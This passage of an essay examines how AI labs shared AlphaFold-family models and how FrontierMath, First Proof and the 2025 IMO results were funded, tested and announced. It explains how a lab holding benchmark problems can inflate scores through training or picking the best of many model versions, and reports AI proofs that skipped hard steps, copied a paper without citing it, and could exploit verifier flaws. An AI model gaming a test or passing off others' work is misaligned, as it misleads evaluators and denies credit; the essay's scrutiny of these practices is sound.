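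Isomorphic's commercial value has since risen sharply. The company raised $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November 2026, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Isomorphic Labs (2026) called its technology proprietary when it announced the last round. It also said that its drugs, none of which had yet entered a clinical trial, had given positive results in preclinical work.

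Isomorphic Labs presented a system called IsoDDE on 10 February 2026. The company reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of a public test of drug-like molecules, and that it produced 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions of how antibodies attach to their targets. It also reported that IsoDDE was better than the best physics-based methods at estimating how tightly a drug would bind. Isomorphic published these results in a 27-page report with few details of the method, and did not release the code or the model.

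Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who works on open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. But he added that "we know nothing of the details". Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said the company had no plans to reveal them, though he hoped the report would "galvanize" other teams.

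### What outsiders could check

AlphaFold 3 had its first blind test at CASP in 2024, before DeepMind released the code. Arne Elofsson of Stockholm University, who had signed the open letter, entered predictions from the public server. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 3 was somewhat better than a standard version of AlphaFold 2 at predicting how proteins fit together, with an average score of 0.53 against 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference disappeared when another team ran AlphaFold 2 many more times for each protein. Elofsson also had to discard 309 of his 420 models of RNA complexes because they had atoms on top of each other, a fault that the AlphaFold 3 paper had warned would occur occasionally.

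The server's limits left AlphaFold 3's most valuable feature, its predictions for drug-like molecules, largely untested. Elofsson could not enter the molecules that CASP had chosen, so he ran the most similar ones on the server's list and fitted the real ones into the results. He also submitted these predictions in the wrong file format, and they received no official score.

Other groups built their own versions. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* traces one of the best known, Boltz-1, to the backlash over AlphaFold 3. Its developers posted it in November 2024, days after DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code. Their next model, Boltz-2, could estimate how tightly a drug binds, which AlphaFold 3 could not. The same review still judged AlphaFold 3 better at predicting structures. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium, a nonprofit group of universities and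 companies, released OpenFold3 with its weights, training code and training data. The consortium reported that OpenFold3 was competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most tasks but had room to improve on antibodies.

In July 2026 Aureka AI Research, a company team, released OpenDDE for anyone to use, including commercially. In *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026), the team reported that OpenDDE correctly predicted 66 percent of antibody attachments in a set of recently published structures, compared with 51 percent for the next-best open model. The team described OpenDDE as reaching IsoDDE's level of accuracy, but its own comparison of models by training effort still shows a gap. Other researchers can rerun OpenDDE and dispute its results, whereas for IsoDDE they have only the scores that Isomorphic chose to publish.

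Outsiders also can't tell why IsoDDE does so well. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda, noted that Isomorphic had tried to get private structures from drug companies, so nobody outside knows how much extra data contributed. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential, because his team was still making gains with public data. The reason matters to academics, who could copy a better algorithm but not a drug company's archive. It also matters for judging the scores, since a test on unfamiliar molecules is convincing only if the model wasn't trained on similar ones.

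Even so, other developers learned from the IsoDDE report that a much better system was possible. Corso called it a new baseline to match and then pass.

### Why the releases differed

| | AlphaFold 2 (2021) | AlphaFold 3 (2024) | IsoDDE (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in drug design | Shapes of single proteins | How drugs and proteins fit together | Fit and strength of binding |
| Description | Full paper | Full paper with pseudocode | Report with few details of the method |
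| Code | Open | Withheld for six months, then open for non-commercial use | Withheld |
| Weights | Open | Academics only, on request, after six months | Withheld |
| Free predictions | Database of over 200 million | Server with a daily limit | None |

Each system was more useful for designing drugs than the one before, and its owners shared less of it, as one would expect if commercial value drove the decisions. DeepMind's own explanation in 2024 is stronger evidence. It gave a commercial motive, which a company facing protests from scientists has little reason to invent.

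One weakness of the comparison is that different people may have made the three decisions. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, the two companies published AlphaFold 3 together, and IsoDDE belongs to Isomorphic alone. Hassabis led both companies, but managers of a drug company, unlike those of a research laboratory, owe investors a return. DeepMind also kept sharing after Hassabis founded Isomorphic, releasing most of the 200 million predictions in 2022. Giving away the shapes of single proteins probably did little harm to Isomorphic's business.

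The openness of AlphaFold 2 is only modest evidence of goodwill. An academic team published a rival program, RoseTTAFold, in the same year, so DeepMind had less to gain from secrecy. The open release also made DeepMind famous among biologists, and in 2024 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won half of the chemistry Nobel for predicting protein shapes. A lab that wanted only attention might have done much the same. DeepMind's help in updating the AlphaFold database in 2025 is better evidence that someone at the company cares about its users, because the prize was already won and few people outside biology would notice. Still, the work was cheap by Google's standards, and the database had been out of date for years.

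Biosecurity could explain some of the restrictions on AlphaFold 3. Someone designing a toxin might want to test new molecules, and an application form lets DeepMind refuse suspicious users. But biosecurity doesn't explain the ban on commercial use, since a drug company is no more likely than a university to build a weapon. If it had been the main reason for withholding the code, DeepMind would probably also have said so during the protest, when it would have been a better defence than commercial interest.

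DeepMind paid for the computers behind the server, which explains the daily limit. That cost is a poor explanation for withholding the code, since researchers could have run it on their own computers. Six months is not an unreasonable time to prepare code for thousands of strangers, but Dunbrack needed only a copy he could run for his review.

DeepMind's response to the letter counts in its favour, because it gave academics something it had wanted to keep and met its deadline after most of the press had stopped covering the story. But one reviewer's repeated private requests had failed, and DeepMind agreed only after hundreds of people signed the public letter. The argument had not changed, which suggests that DeepMind's reputation among scientists mattered at least as much as the argument's merits.

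Isomorphic's secrecy is compatible with goodwill towards patients. Clinical trials are expensive, and investors may not pay for them if competitors can use the same system to find the same drugs. If the drugs work, patients could gain more from them than biologists would have gained from the code. Structural biologists may still feel badly treated, because AlphaFold was trained on structures they had made public. Isomorphic continues to rely on shared data. In written evidence to the UK Parliament in 2026, it listed the UK Biobank among its sources and asked the government to make health data more accessible, while describing its own models as proprietary.

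Now that Isomorphic has IsoDDE and open models rival AlphaFold 3 on many tasks, Google DeepMind could probably lift the remaining restrictions without losing much. It had not done so by November 2026, when *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) cited terms of use last modified two years earlier. Perhaps nobody at the company has reconsidered the restrictions, but they still hinder researchers. In October 2026, *Blitz* (2026), which presents a method for making these models faster, said its version of Boltz-2 would be released openly. It could not share the weights of its AlphaFold 3 version, so anyone who wants to use that version has to apply to Google DeepMind first.

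## FrontierMath and First Proof: who controls the test problems

A *benchmark* is a set of problems and scoring rules used to compare AI models. CASP, the protein contest, is a benchmark that DeepMind didn't control. But when FrontierMath, one of the best-known benchmarks in mathematics, began, OpenAI paid for the problems, owned them and could read most of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this.

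### How access to the problems can spoil a score

If a model is trained on a problem and its solution, it may later repeat the answer without being able to work it out. Researchers call this *contamination*. It often happens by accident, because labs train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where people discuss published problems. To know whether its model has really improved, a lab needs unpublished problems, and hard ones take experts a long time to write.

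A lab with its own copy of a benchmark can also inflate its score without training on the problems, and without intending to cheat. Suppose it has 20 versions of a model, each with a 10 percent chance of solving any one of 100 problems. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will typically solve about 16. If the lab picks that version and announces 16 percent, the model will probably get about 10 percent on new problems.

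Having the problems also helps a lab build better models. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explained that a lab can run the test on many small experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. An outside evaluator who tests only finished models gives the lab much less feedback.

Evaluators can protect a benchmark by keeping a *held-out set*, a group of problems whose solutions the lab has never seen. If a model does much better on the other problems, its score on those problems is probably inflated.

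### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days, and a program can check the answer. Epoch AI reported at the time that models solved less than 2 percent of them.

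Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or use online tools such as Overleaf. According to the LessWrong post, most people, including most contractors, seemed to believe that the problems would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and said the model had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath. About seven hours earlier, Epoch had posted a new version of its paper that thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI. The LessWrong post, published the next month, complained that Epoch had not told the contributors about the funding, even on the day it became public.

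Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then gave the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions for all but 50, for which it would get only the statements. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it could not give the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement and received only shortly before the o3 announcement.

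Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in the comments on the LessWrong post. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who was paying or that OpenAI could see much of the dataset, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told some mathematicians that a lab was paying, without naming it. Epoch later said the contract had allowed it to tell every contributor that an AI company was sponsoring the work. So OpenAI's terms explain why Epoch didn't name it, but not why Epoch didn't tell many contributors about the sponsorship at all.

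Epoch was also slow to be clear about the held-out problems. Besiroglu wrote as if the set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said it was still in development and that Epoch could not vouch for OpenAI's score until it had run its own test. Glazer personally thought the score was legitimate.

OpenAI denied using the problems to improve its models. Its researcher Nat McAleese wrote that FrontierMath had not guided the development of o3 or the earlier o1. Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. McAleese's statement also rules out using scores on them to choose between versions of a model, but outsiders could not check it. One commenter found the statement plausible for o3 because the mathematicians had started writing problems only around September, which left OpenAI little time to use them.

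### The two o3 scores

On 18 April 2025, after o3 had gone on sale, Epoch published its own test of the model. o3 scored about 10 percent, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

Several things had changed since December. OpenAI had tested a prerelease model and said it had tuned the released one for speed, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. The ARC Prize Foundation said that every released version was smaller than the one it had tested earlier for a different benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that OpenAI may have used a set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290, and may also have given the model better software tools or more computing time per problem.

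According to Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI had disclosed a second, lower score in its December results, which matched Epoch's. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone from Epoch wrote that the team didn't know what the higher scores for o3 and o3-mini meant, but was fairly sure the public couldn't get that performance.

The gap between the scores is therefore poor evidence of contamination. If the released o3 had memorised the solutions, it should have done well in Epoch's test too, because OpenAI had the solutions to most of those problems. A better complaint is that OpenAI advertised a score of 25 percent, compared with about 2 percent for most rival models, when the model customers would get scored closer to 10 percent. That was still a large improvement, but smaller than the one advertised.

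Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* provides a later, more direct check. It reports how OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro did in 2025 on 48 harder problems that OpenAI had also funded. OpenAI had the solutions to 28, and Epoch held out the other 20. Across two runs, the model solved eight different problems, including five held-out ones. It therefore solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI couldn't see and 11 percent of those it could, the opposite of what one would expect from contamination. The numbers are small, and the two groups may not have been equally difficult, but the results support OpenAI's denial.

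These scores are now out of date. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). On the corrected version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 87 percent of the main set and 88 percent of the hardest problems, as The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved about 75 percent of the hardest problems. If OpenAI's access ever gave it an advantage, a rival without that access had overtaken it by June 2026. With scores this high, the benchmark has little room left to distinguish the best models.

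### First Proof

In early 2026 eleven mathematicians tried to run a test that no company controlled. They chose ten questions from their own research that they had answered but not published. Most were small steps in larger papers, and the proofs were about five pages or less. They posted the questions with encrypted answers and released the answers about a week later, on 13 February. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) states that the mathematicians had no funding and that none of them would work for or advise an AI company during the project.

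Keeping the questions from the labs was still difficult. The mathematicians tested about 20 of them on Google's and OpenAI's models to find out which were too easy. They turned off the setting that let the companies train on their chats, but by their reading of the terms, Google would still keep the text for three days and OpenAI for 30.

Anyone could enter this first round, using any model and any amount of human help. The Sociable reported that publicly available models offered proofs for all ten questions, and that two were correct. OpenAI first said it had likely solved six with its internal model, then lowered the count to at least five. Harvard FAS reported that all entrants had together solved at least six. Scientific American described the companies' internal efforts as opaque and far better than their public models.

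OpenAI disclosed how much its staff had helped. They had suggested that the model retry promising strategies, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and in some cases picked the best of several attempts. The company also posted examples that imitated these exchanges, but not the complete transcripts the organisers had hoped for. The model was still in training that week. It solved two of the problems at first and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training went on. The five successes therefore came from several versions of the model, with some human selection, and can't be used as a score for one system.

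The organisers wrote much stricter rules for the second round. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), they ran every system themselves between 28 May and 1 June. Each system had 24 hours to work on ten new problems without human help, and could use only publicly available models. The organisers could publish all the code, logs and answers. They tried out the problems beforehand on a service that promised to keep no data.

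Four systems entered: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three built by university teams on top of public models. They produced 39 proofs. Thirty mathematicians refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written each one, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. The best system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

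The referees found that the systems often wrote out routine steps in great detail and skipped the hardest ones. They also found serious failures to credit other people's work. Richard Schwartz had set a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands, having answered the original in an earlier paper. Three systems solved it by adapting his argument. One followed his paper line by line in places, down to the labels on his diagrams, and never cited it.

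ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's whole run cost $117. Checking the output took 30 experts, some of whom spent two days together at Harvard.

The third round, published on 14 October 2026, made the systems responsible for some of the checking. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a wrong proof could lose points, while a blank answer or one labeled as partial scored zero for correctness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems and ProofCouncil, a university system that had also entered the second round, solved nine, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Siege, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, solved three and declined to answer five. The problems and scoring had changed since June, so the higher scores aren't a simple measure of progress.

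Gulf News' *Elite maths trial shows AI still falls short of top human problem-solvers* reported that the strict rules kept Google's mathematics system Aletheia and Anthropic's unreleased Claude Mythos out of the second round because nobody could verify that they had worked without human help. As a result, the round did not show mathematicians what the labs could do beyond their public models.

First Proof eventually took money from AI companies. By June, Anthropic and OpenAI had made unconditional donations, and a grant from Google.org was pending. The organisers disclosed this with the results. They said the money paid for creating problems and checking solutions, including modest research funding for the referees, and that none went to the editors or directors. A company could still stop donating if it disliked its scores, but it got no early access to the problems.

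In February, OpenAI said it wanted to discuss a more rigorous test with the organisers. It then kept its word, at some risk of embarrassment, by entering a public model under rules that let the organisers publish any result.

### Problems that nobody has solved

For *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, Epoch instead asked mathematicians for questions from their own fields that they and others had failed to solve, so there is no solution for a lab to see in advance. A program tests each proposed answer. One problem asked for a polynomial with a particular kind of symmetry. A program can quickly check whether a polynomial has that symmetry, but nobody knew how to find one that does.

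The benchmark began with 14 problems and had grown to 50 by the end of July 2026. Once somebody publishes a solution, later models can learn it, so Epoch AI retires the problem and doesn't give models a percentage score. In *About FrontierMath*, Epoch guesses that between 10 and 40 percent of the problems are impossible.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, supported the project, and Epoch AI owns it. Any company can buy access to the verifiers, but Epoch says only OpenAI has. A buyer that finds a solution must notify Epoch and the mathematician who proposed the problem, and all three have the right to publish it jointly. The mathematicians can still work on their own problems. These terms are much better than those the FrontierMath contributors had, but the condition that Epoch published covers only successes. OpenAI could try a problem a thousand times without the mathematician who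 proposed it ever hearing about the failures.

Credit is hard to assign even when a verifier can check the solution. When a team found the polynomial in August 2026, one member said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch recorded the problem as solved by humans, and in September it added a category for joint solutions.

The three mathematicians on the editorial board want more from the benchmark than scores. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester asks whether AI can invent new techniques or only combine existing ones, and he urges readers to study the methods instead of counting solutions. He also hopes the list will steer AI towards questions that mathematicians care about. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto mainly wants "some interesting math". He warns that a model might exploit a flaw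 in a verifier, so people will still have to read the answers. Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis, likes that any success adds to mathematics, but notes that the format suits counterexamples. He says a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would meet the benchmark's requirement for checkable answers, but a proof would not.

Epoch and Bloom used *FrontierMath Erdős*, a set of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, to supply the missing count of AI models' failures. Epoch AI complained in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that AI companies had produced the most impressive results but disclosed little about their experiments. So Epoch gave each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300, and required a proof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none.

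Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and its total rose to five. Reaching five cost over $220,000, most of it spent on failed attempts, though no successful one cost more than $1,384. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by late October. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release, for which the company had tried about 4,000 problems.

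### What contributors got, and what they should have known

| | FrontierMath, first 300 problems | First Proof, second round | FrontierMath: Open Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | OpenAI | Foundations, Anthropic and OpenAI | Schmidt Sciences and sales of verifiers |
| Control of the problems | OpenAI owned them | Organisers kept them private, then published them | Epoch owns the benchmark and publishes the problems |
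| What a lab could see before testing | OpenAI had most of the solutions | No solutions | No solutions exist, but any lab can buy the verifiers |
| What contributors get if a model succeeds | No stated right to hear of it | Published answers and referees' reports | Notice and a share in publication |

The FrontierMath contributors got money and, in some cases, their names on a paper. A reader of the LessWrong post estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that contributors were paid $300 to $1,000 a problem and that the whole benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. If that is roughly right, OpenAI got a bargain. It could use the problems to measure its models whenever it liked, and it had an impressive number for a product announcement.

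Some mathematicians might have asked for more money if they had known who the customer was, since people often accept lower pay from a nonprofit, and others might have refused to take part. Several commenters believed that some contributors wanted to help the public watch for dangerous AI abilities and would not have wanted to help a lab develop them.

To give informed consent, contributors needed to know that OpenAI was paying, that it would own the problems and see the solutions, and whether it could use them to train or improve its models. Epoch could have revealed that an AI company was the sponsor, but by Besiroglu's account, the contract didn't let it reveal OpenAI's access. No contributor could have given informed consent under those terms, so Epoch should have refused to recruit anyone until OpenAI changed the terms.

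A written ban on training would also have been better than a verbal one. One contributor commented that even a written ban wouldn't be very reassuring, partly because it was unclear how anyone would check that OpenAI had complied. Another commenter replied that breaking a written promise carries more legal risk than breaking a verbal one. Both are right, and the best protection is to withhold the solutions, as Epoch later did with part of the set.

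OpenAI behaved better in some respects than its secrecy suggests. It let Epoch publish unflattering results, which Epoch did in April 2025, and Besiroglu said OpenAI had fully supported the held-out set. A company that wanted only a good headline would have had little reason to agree to either, though a lab also needs an accurate test for its own research. The secrecy is harder to defend, because it denied the mathematicians the chance to decide whether to work for OpenAI. OpenAI may have kept the secret for an ordinary commercial reason, to stop rivals from learning what it was working on.

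Epoch promised in its statement to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both to the public. It now states on its benchmark pages that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and on the page for *Open Problems* that OpenAI is the only buyer. Epoch also disclosed that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, paid for a test of its Grok 4 model. Epoch seems to have kept its promise to the public, but only the contributors know what it now tells them before they start.

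## The 2025 Olympiad and Erdős announcements

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for pre-university students, gives AI labs another set of new problems that they don't control. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported scoring 35 out of 42 on that year's problems. They announced the same score in different ways, which allows a cleaner comparison than the three AlphaFold releases, where the systems also differed in commercial value.

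### The contest and the scores

The Olympiad began in 1959. Each country can send six students, who write proofs for six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. A complete proof earns seven points. About half of the students get medals. At the 2025 Olympiad in Australia, 67 of the 630 students won gold, which took at least 35 points. Five had perfect scores, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025).

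Graders called coordinators mark the proofs. They agree on a marking scheme before they see any student's work, then settle each mark in a meeting with the leader of the student's team, who makes the best honest case for more points. Evan Chen, a coordinator that year, describes the process in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (Chen, 2025).

Both models solved the first five problems and scored zero on the sixth, which only six students solved completely. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists grade its proofs. Google DeepMind arranged for IMO coordinators to mark its proofs by the same criteria they used for students (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed DeepMind's score. Both companies posted their proofs, so anyone could check them.

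The official grade covered only the proofs. Dolinar said the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they had used or whether people had helped. OpenAI's Noam Brown said his company's attempt was "very expensive" but would not give a figure.

Some coordinators were unhappy about the grading. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. Its author wrote that no formal rules governed the companies' participation, and that the IMO publishes a student's mark even if it is zero. A company with a bad score could say nothing. Another grader, sragavan99, wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that claims of official grading were "misrepresentations at best", since consulting a few graders is not the same as going through the IMO's own channels.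 DeepMind's claim is better supported because Dolinar vouched for it publicly.

### Who asked whom to wait

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| About May | The IMO invites OpenAI to try a formal version of the contest, in Lean, and OpenAI declines |
| 19 July | Students receive their medals at the closing ceremony |
| 19 July, about 6 pm in Queensland | OpenAI announces its score |
| 21 July | Google DeepMind announces its score |
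| 28 July | The organisers' requested date for announcements; Harmonic, a smaller AI company, announces a gold-level result |

The organisers wanted companies to delay their announcements until the students had received some attention, but accounts differ on what the organisers asked for and which companies they asked. According to a Reuters story in GDN Online, the IMO asked the companies that had cooperated with it, including Google, to publish on 28 July. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the IMO's board had asked "all AI labs" to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received "the acclamation they deserved" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

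OpenAI was not one of the cooperating companies. Brown said his team had spoken before announcing to a board member, who had asked them to wait until after the award ceremony. "At no point did anyone request that we announce later than that," he wrote. He also said the IMO had offered OpenAI only the Lean version, and never a way to take part in ordinary language.

Joseph Myers, who was at the closing party, asked the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel, about OpenAI's announcement. He posted her answer the same day in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), a discussion among users of Lean. She was happy for him to say that the jury and coordinators generally thought it "rude and inappropriate" to announce so close to the contest. Myers added that the coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony, but said he could not speak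 for the board. He was not neutral, since he went on to call the announcement typical of AI companies that take whatever they want, but he was reporting a conversation he had just had.

The most damaging account, and the weakest, comes from a commenter on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, who wrote that the organisers had directly asked OpenAI to wait and that OpenAI had announced before the closing ceremony. Part of this came from an unnamed friend. The timing is almost certainly wrong, because sragavan99, who strongly disapproved of the announcement, wrote that it came within an hour after the students got their medals. The commenter may have confused the ceremony with the party, since *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* places the announcement after the ceremony but before the party.

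The first-hand accounts can all be true. The cooperating companies had 28 July as the date for announcing results, OpenAI had spoken with one board member, and many of the organizers expected every company to wait a week. It is still unclear whether anybody told OpenAI about 28 July before it announced. If nobody did, OpenAI did not defy a request, though it still offended the organizers.

### What a delay would have cost

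The students had the most to lose from an early announcement. sragavan99 argued that they deserved "to be in the sole limelight for much longer than one hour", and that the press covered the models instead of them. Most newspapers pay little attention to the Olympiad, so it is hard to know how much of that coverage the students would otherwise have got. *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* did mention the students in its headline, but as the models' opponents.

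The organisers lost some control over their own event. OpenAI's announcement also put pressure on its rivals to hurry, and sragavan99 blamed it for the requests to graders at the party. IOI's *IC 2025 Jul minutes* (2025) record a July 2025 meeting at which the committee that runs the International Olympiad in Informatics discussed AI companies that had been in talks about sponsorship and had been invited to compete. One member cited the "immense backlash" against the IMO as a warning.

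A week's delay would have done the public almost no harm. OpenAI said it would not release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months, so no customer or mathematician was waiting to use it. The date also did not affect what OpenAI learned about its model, which was apparently little. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. Early publication also made outside checking harder. Myers had warned in June that hasty announcements would come out while many of the people best able to comment were busy at the contest or travelling home.

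OpenAI risked losing the chance to be first to announce if it waited. Gold at the Olympiad had been a goal for years. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the interviewer recalled seeing it on the slides when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pitched to the investment firm in 2021. On the day of the announcement, a screenshot of a chat saying that DeepMind also had gold was circulating. If OpenAI's staff had seen it, they had good reason to think that waiting would mean announcing second or sharing the news with several others.

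A common date could have removed this problem, because in the payoff model at the start, labs lose nothing by waiting if they all wait and trust each other to do so. The organisers' date of 28 July would have done this, but it seems to have applied only to companies that cooperated, so any other company could publish first and take attention from those that had agreed to wait. The organisers could have avoided some of this by sending every large lab the same written request. OpenAI could also have asked the organisers what they wanted, instead of relying on a single board member.

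OpenAI deserves some credit for asking anyone at all. But Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei pointed out in the announcement that many of his colleagues had been Olympiad contestants. They should have been able to guess how the students would feel about an announcement that evening. OpenAI most likely cared enough about the students to let the ceremony finish, but not enough to risk losing first place.

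### Why DeepMind waited

DeepMind's Thang Luong told Axios that the company had waited to announce out of respect for the students. Hassabis said the same, and suggested that DeepMind could have announced on the Friday, before OpenAI, in which case it gave up the first headline by waiting.

However, if Hassabis believed that the board had asked all labs to wait, he had little reason to fear that a rival would publish first. DeepMind also wanted the organisers' official grade, which made its result more credible than OpenAI's. Publishing without permission could have lost it Dolinar's endorsement and perhaps an invitation the next year. Nobody has produced a contract that required DeepMind to wait, but the request came from the people marking its proofs.

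DeepMind also got good publicity. When it announced its result, the first comment in *gdm claims gold medal* (Thaman, 2025), another discussion among Lean users, called the result impressive and the wait "respectful". Hassabis made sure people knew about the wait by posting about it himself.

There is some evidence that the DeepMind team thought about publicity beforehand. In June the mathematician Patrick Massot wrote that the people behind AlphaProof, DeepMind's earlier Olympiad system, said they were not interested in competing in 2025 because a gold medal would surprise nobody and anything less would look like a failure. Massot thought this might be a bluff.

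DeepMind's earlier conduct is slightly better evidence of goodwill. Oliver Nash, who worked on its 2024 attempt, wrote in *openai claiming gold medal results* (Jiang, 2025) that the team had promised that year to share nothing until the competition ended. He explained that the Olympiad was "a kids event" and that the children should have time to celebrate before companies advertised themselves. Nash had left DeepMind by the time he wrote this, so he had less reason to flatter it. Taken literally, though, the promise was no stricter than the one OpenAI says it kept in 2025.

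DeepMind did not wait until 28 July either. Dolinar told Reuters that the IMO allowed the cooperating companies to publish on Monday 21 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and DeepMind did so that day. Waiting another week would have done the students little good because the press was already writing about AI, though a company that cared only about the students might have kept to the original date.

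Harmonic did keep to the date and announce on the 28th, which was considerate. It also had less to gain from hurrying once two much larger companies had published, and the date suited the app it launched with the announcement, as *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* shows.

DeepMind's wait is therefore weak evidence of goodwill. Someone there may well have cared about the students, but a company that wanted only a certified result and a good reputation among mathematicians would also have waited.

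### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Three months later, OpenAI staff publicised a result that their model had not achieved. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems Paul Erdős posed and shows which are still open. In October 2025 a post on X reported that GPT-5 had found a 20-year-old solution to problem 339.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew. The mathematician Mark Sellke followed up with ten problems that were "listed as open" and eleven more on which GPT-5 had made partial progress. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and that all of them had been open for decades.

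In fact, GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the ten problems. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to Futurism's *Do the Math*, he explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution.

Weil deleted his post. OpenAI's Sebastien Bubeck had made a similar claim, which 100,000 people had viewed, and he backtracked the next day, according to Marcus. Hassabis called the episode "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also criticized it. Both worked for OpenAI's competitors, so Bloom's correction deserves much more weight than their remarks.

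The search was still useful. A solution to an Erdős problem may be in an old paper that uses different terms or proves the result on the way to something else, so even a specialist like Bloom can miss it. Finding the paper spares other mathematicians from working on a solved problem, and the person who solved it finally gets credit. AGMAI later asked labs to search the literature in a similar way before releasing their own proofs.

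Weil's wording hid all this. To "find" a solution can mean to look it up or to work it out, but because he called the problems "previously unsolved", readers could only take him to mean that GPT-5 had worked out the solutions. Sellke had accurately described the problems as "listed as open". By leaving out "listed as", Weil's post gave GPT-5 credit that belonged to the mathematicians whose papers it had found.

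Weil's claim was probably a mistake and not a lie, because anyone who knew it was false would have expected Bloom to say so within hours. But Weil could have asked Bloom before posting. He had less reason to check a claim that made his company look good, and his eagerness for good news could have led him to mislead the public without meaning to.

AI systems have since solved Erdős problems that really were open, including some in OpenAI's release of October 2026.

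### The 2026 Olympiad

The July 2026 Olympiad took place in Shanghai. The first companies to announce results were both Chinese: Huawei and Xiaohongshu, which runs the social network RedNote. Both reported perfect scores. Only seven of the 666 students got perfect scores.

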